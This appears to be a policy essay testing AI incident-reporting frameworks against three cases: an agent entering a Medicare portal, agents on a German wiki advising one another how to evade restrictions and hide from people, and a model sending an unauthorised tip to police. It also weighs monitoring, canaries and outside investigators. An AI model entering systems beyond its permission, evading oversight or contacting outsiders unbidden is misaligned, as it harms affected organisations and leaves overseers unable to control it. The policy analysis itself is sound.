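The wiki has two columns because OpenAI hasn't said when it found out. It may have known on 22 June, when most of the agents' activity stopped, or only weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. The column for the later date assumes 21 August.

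| | Medicare portal, known 12 August | German wiki, known 22 June | German wiki, known 21 August | Philadelphia tip, known 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 6-day target | 20 August | 30 June | 31 August | 6 October |
| OpenAI's 12-day target | 28 August | 9 July | 9 September | 15 October |
| OpenAI's slow track | No date | No date | No date | No date |
| Federal practices | No date | No date | No date | No date |
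| Simple notice within 72 hours | 15 August | 25 June | 24 August | 1 October |
| What happened | Agency told on 10 September | Researchers published on 4 September | Researchers published on 4 September | Police told on 7 or 8 October, public on 9 October |

**The Medicare portal incident** would probably have gone on OpenAI's slow track, since the agent had entered an outside organisation's system. OpenAI would then have had no deadline, so its 29-day wait would have been consistent with its own framework. The faster tracks might have been worse, because they set a deadline for telling the public but not the website's owner. A report on 20 August could therefore have drawn attention to a security flaw that Services Australia didn't know about.

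Under the federal practices, reports go to the right recipient. Services Australia's staff would also have received the agent's transcript. They could then have checked for themselves whether the agent had reached any credentials, which OpenAI's email appears to have gotten wrong. But a developer could have followed the practices and still waited until September to send the transcript.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal would have sent the notice to an American authority, which would have had to pass it to the Australian government. They want governments to share such information with allies, but they also favour periodic reports for many less urgent events. If OpenAI had put the Medicare breach in a quarterly report at the end of September, Australia could have learned of it later than it did.

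Asking for a full report once an event is over raises a further problem. The agent left the portal on 19 June, but the hole was still open in August. If "over" means that the damage has been repaired, only Services Australia could do that, and it had to hear from OpenAI first.

**The German wiki** is the best argument for a reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. OpenAI's framework covers it by definition, and so does Arnold and Llerena's test of unexpected behaviour. It also fits the federal definition of a control incident fairly well, because the agents advised one another how to evade restrictions and hide from people.

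If OpenAI's staff did know on 22 June, a report by 30 June would have appeared 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI couldn't have compared the wiki activity to that attack. Publication probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Internal alerts on 27 June about a message board didn't stop the tests, though questions from outsiders might have been harder for OpenAI's leaders to miss.

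With the later date, the result depends on which track OpenAI chose. The six-day target falls before the researchers' report, and the 12-day target falls five days after it. OpenAI's staff could also have decided not to publish.

No proposal clearly entitles the wiki's moderator to be notified. The federal practices cover owners of systems that an agent "compromised or exploited", and a lawyer could argue that editing a page anyone may edit is neither. The moderator might have been able to start the reporting process, though. They noticed the strange edits on 2 June, and about half of the account names pointed to OpenAI. A public reporting channel like the one Wei and Heim describe could have brought those names to someone who recognised the problem, 20 days before the agents stopped. The federal guidance also recommends channels for receiving reports. But the moderator had taken the edits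 for spam, which few people report to a government.

**The Philadelphia tip** is more clearly a control incident under the agencies' examples, which include unauthorised communications with outsiders, than under the definition alone. The advice on notifying affected parties fits the tip less well, because the police form worked as intended and the model didn't compromise any police system. A developer that read the guidance literally could therefore report the tip to NIST without telling the police.

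Anthropic's public disclosure came three days after OpenAI's fast-track target and six days before its 12-day target. The 12-day target seems the fairer comparison because Anthropic was conducting a technical review. But a detective working on an unsolved homicide needs a phone call, and OpenAI's framework would have put the tip on a website.

### When a developer finds out late

Every deadline in the table runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of the rules would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic detected the Philadelphia tip, or the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach.

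Some incidents are discovered much faster. OpenAI found the API-key case ten days after it happened and one of the other cases after 22 days, according to Mediafax. OpenAI chose to publish both cases, so they may make its monitoring look better than it is.

A rule could set a deadline for reviewing runs as well as for reporting incidents. If developers had to review every run with live internet access within 30 days, the Philadelphia run would have been due for review by 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found the tip, and the Medicare run by 19 July. A reviewer could still miss the problem, and the reviews would be expensive for a company with billions of runs. But the developer could begin with the small share of actions that submit a form, upload a file or use a password.

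The federal practices come closest to this. They include real-time monitoring and "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it shouldn't. A canary would have been little use in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had allowed the model to visit web pages. A monitor that flagged the form submission would have been more useful. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to study how its guidance on logs should change for AI. Common rules on what to record and how long to keep it would at least make late searches possible.

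### Do outside investigators slow publication?

The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI is the closest this idea has come to a trial. The investigators published on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had promised that report before the investigators arrived, and there is no public evidence that they delayed it. Their request for more transcripts must have added work, but they corrected the public account of the agents' motives, which seems worth a few extra days.

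A developer might use a pending outside investigation as a reason to say nothing. Requiring the preliminary notice before the investigators arrive would remove that excuse. It would also let the investigators work carefully without leaving affected parties uninformed.

Embedded evaluators could be faster, since they would already have access when an incident happened. They would have been most valuable in the wiki case, where somebody at OpenAI may have known in June and the company later decided against disclosure. But a confidentiality agreement with the developer could prevent evaluators from telling the people affected by an incident. If the developer can also end the arrangement at will, evaluators have a strong reason to avoid a dispute. A useful agreement would let them warn affected parties and a regulator after a fixed number of days, without the developer's consent.

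Evaluators probably wouldn't have found the Philadelphia tip sooner among hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they could have confirmed the date Anthropic found it.

### Who pays them?

Each day in October, OpenAI's search of its own logs cost more than all the free computing credit METR's investigators used in their inquiry. An outside group can't easily afford such a search, so the developer will probably have to supply the computing under any arrangement.

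A developer that picks and pays its own investigators can replace the ones it dislikes. Charities can pay investigators instead, as they do for much AI safety research, but the investigators still depend on the developer for access. If a levy on all large developers funded investigators and a public body assigned them to cases, no developer would pay or choose its own. This would require legislation and a public body that could hire people who understand these systems. Until then, publishing the terms of each investigation, as METR did, lets readers judge how independent it was.

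### Should courts see early reports?

GovAI wants companies to be candid early, but the federal practices do not address legal protection for companies that are. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve privilege. If companies take that advice, the agencies may get fewer of the explanations they are asking for.

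American aviation law offers a compromise. Courts hearing damages claims may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which include its view of the probable cause. They can admit factual reports by its investigators. The injured party can still prove what happened, but needs its own expert to argue why it happened.

For AI incidents, the same division would protect a developer's early theory about the cause, which may well be wrong, but not the dates or the list of systems its agent entered. Protecting those facts would be unfair to affected parties such as Services Australia, which had no record of its own to rely on until the developer contacted it. A developer should also have to give notice within a set period to keep its tentative explanation from being quoted in court.
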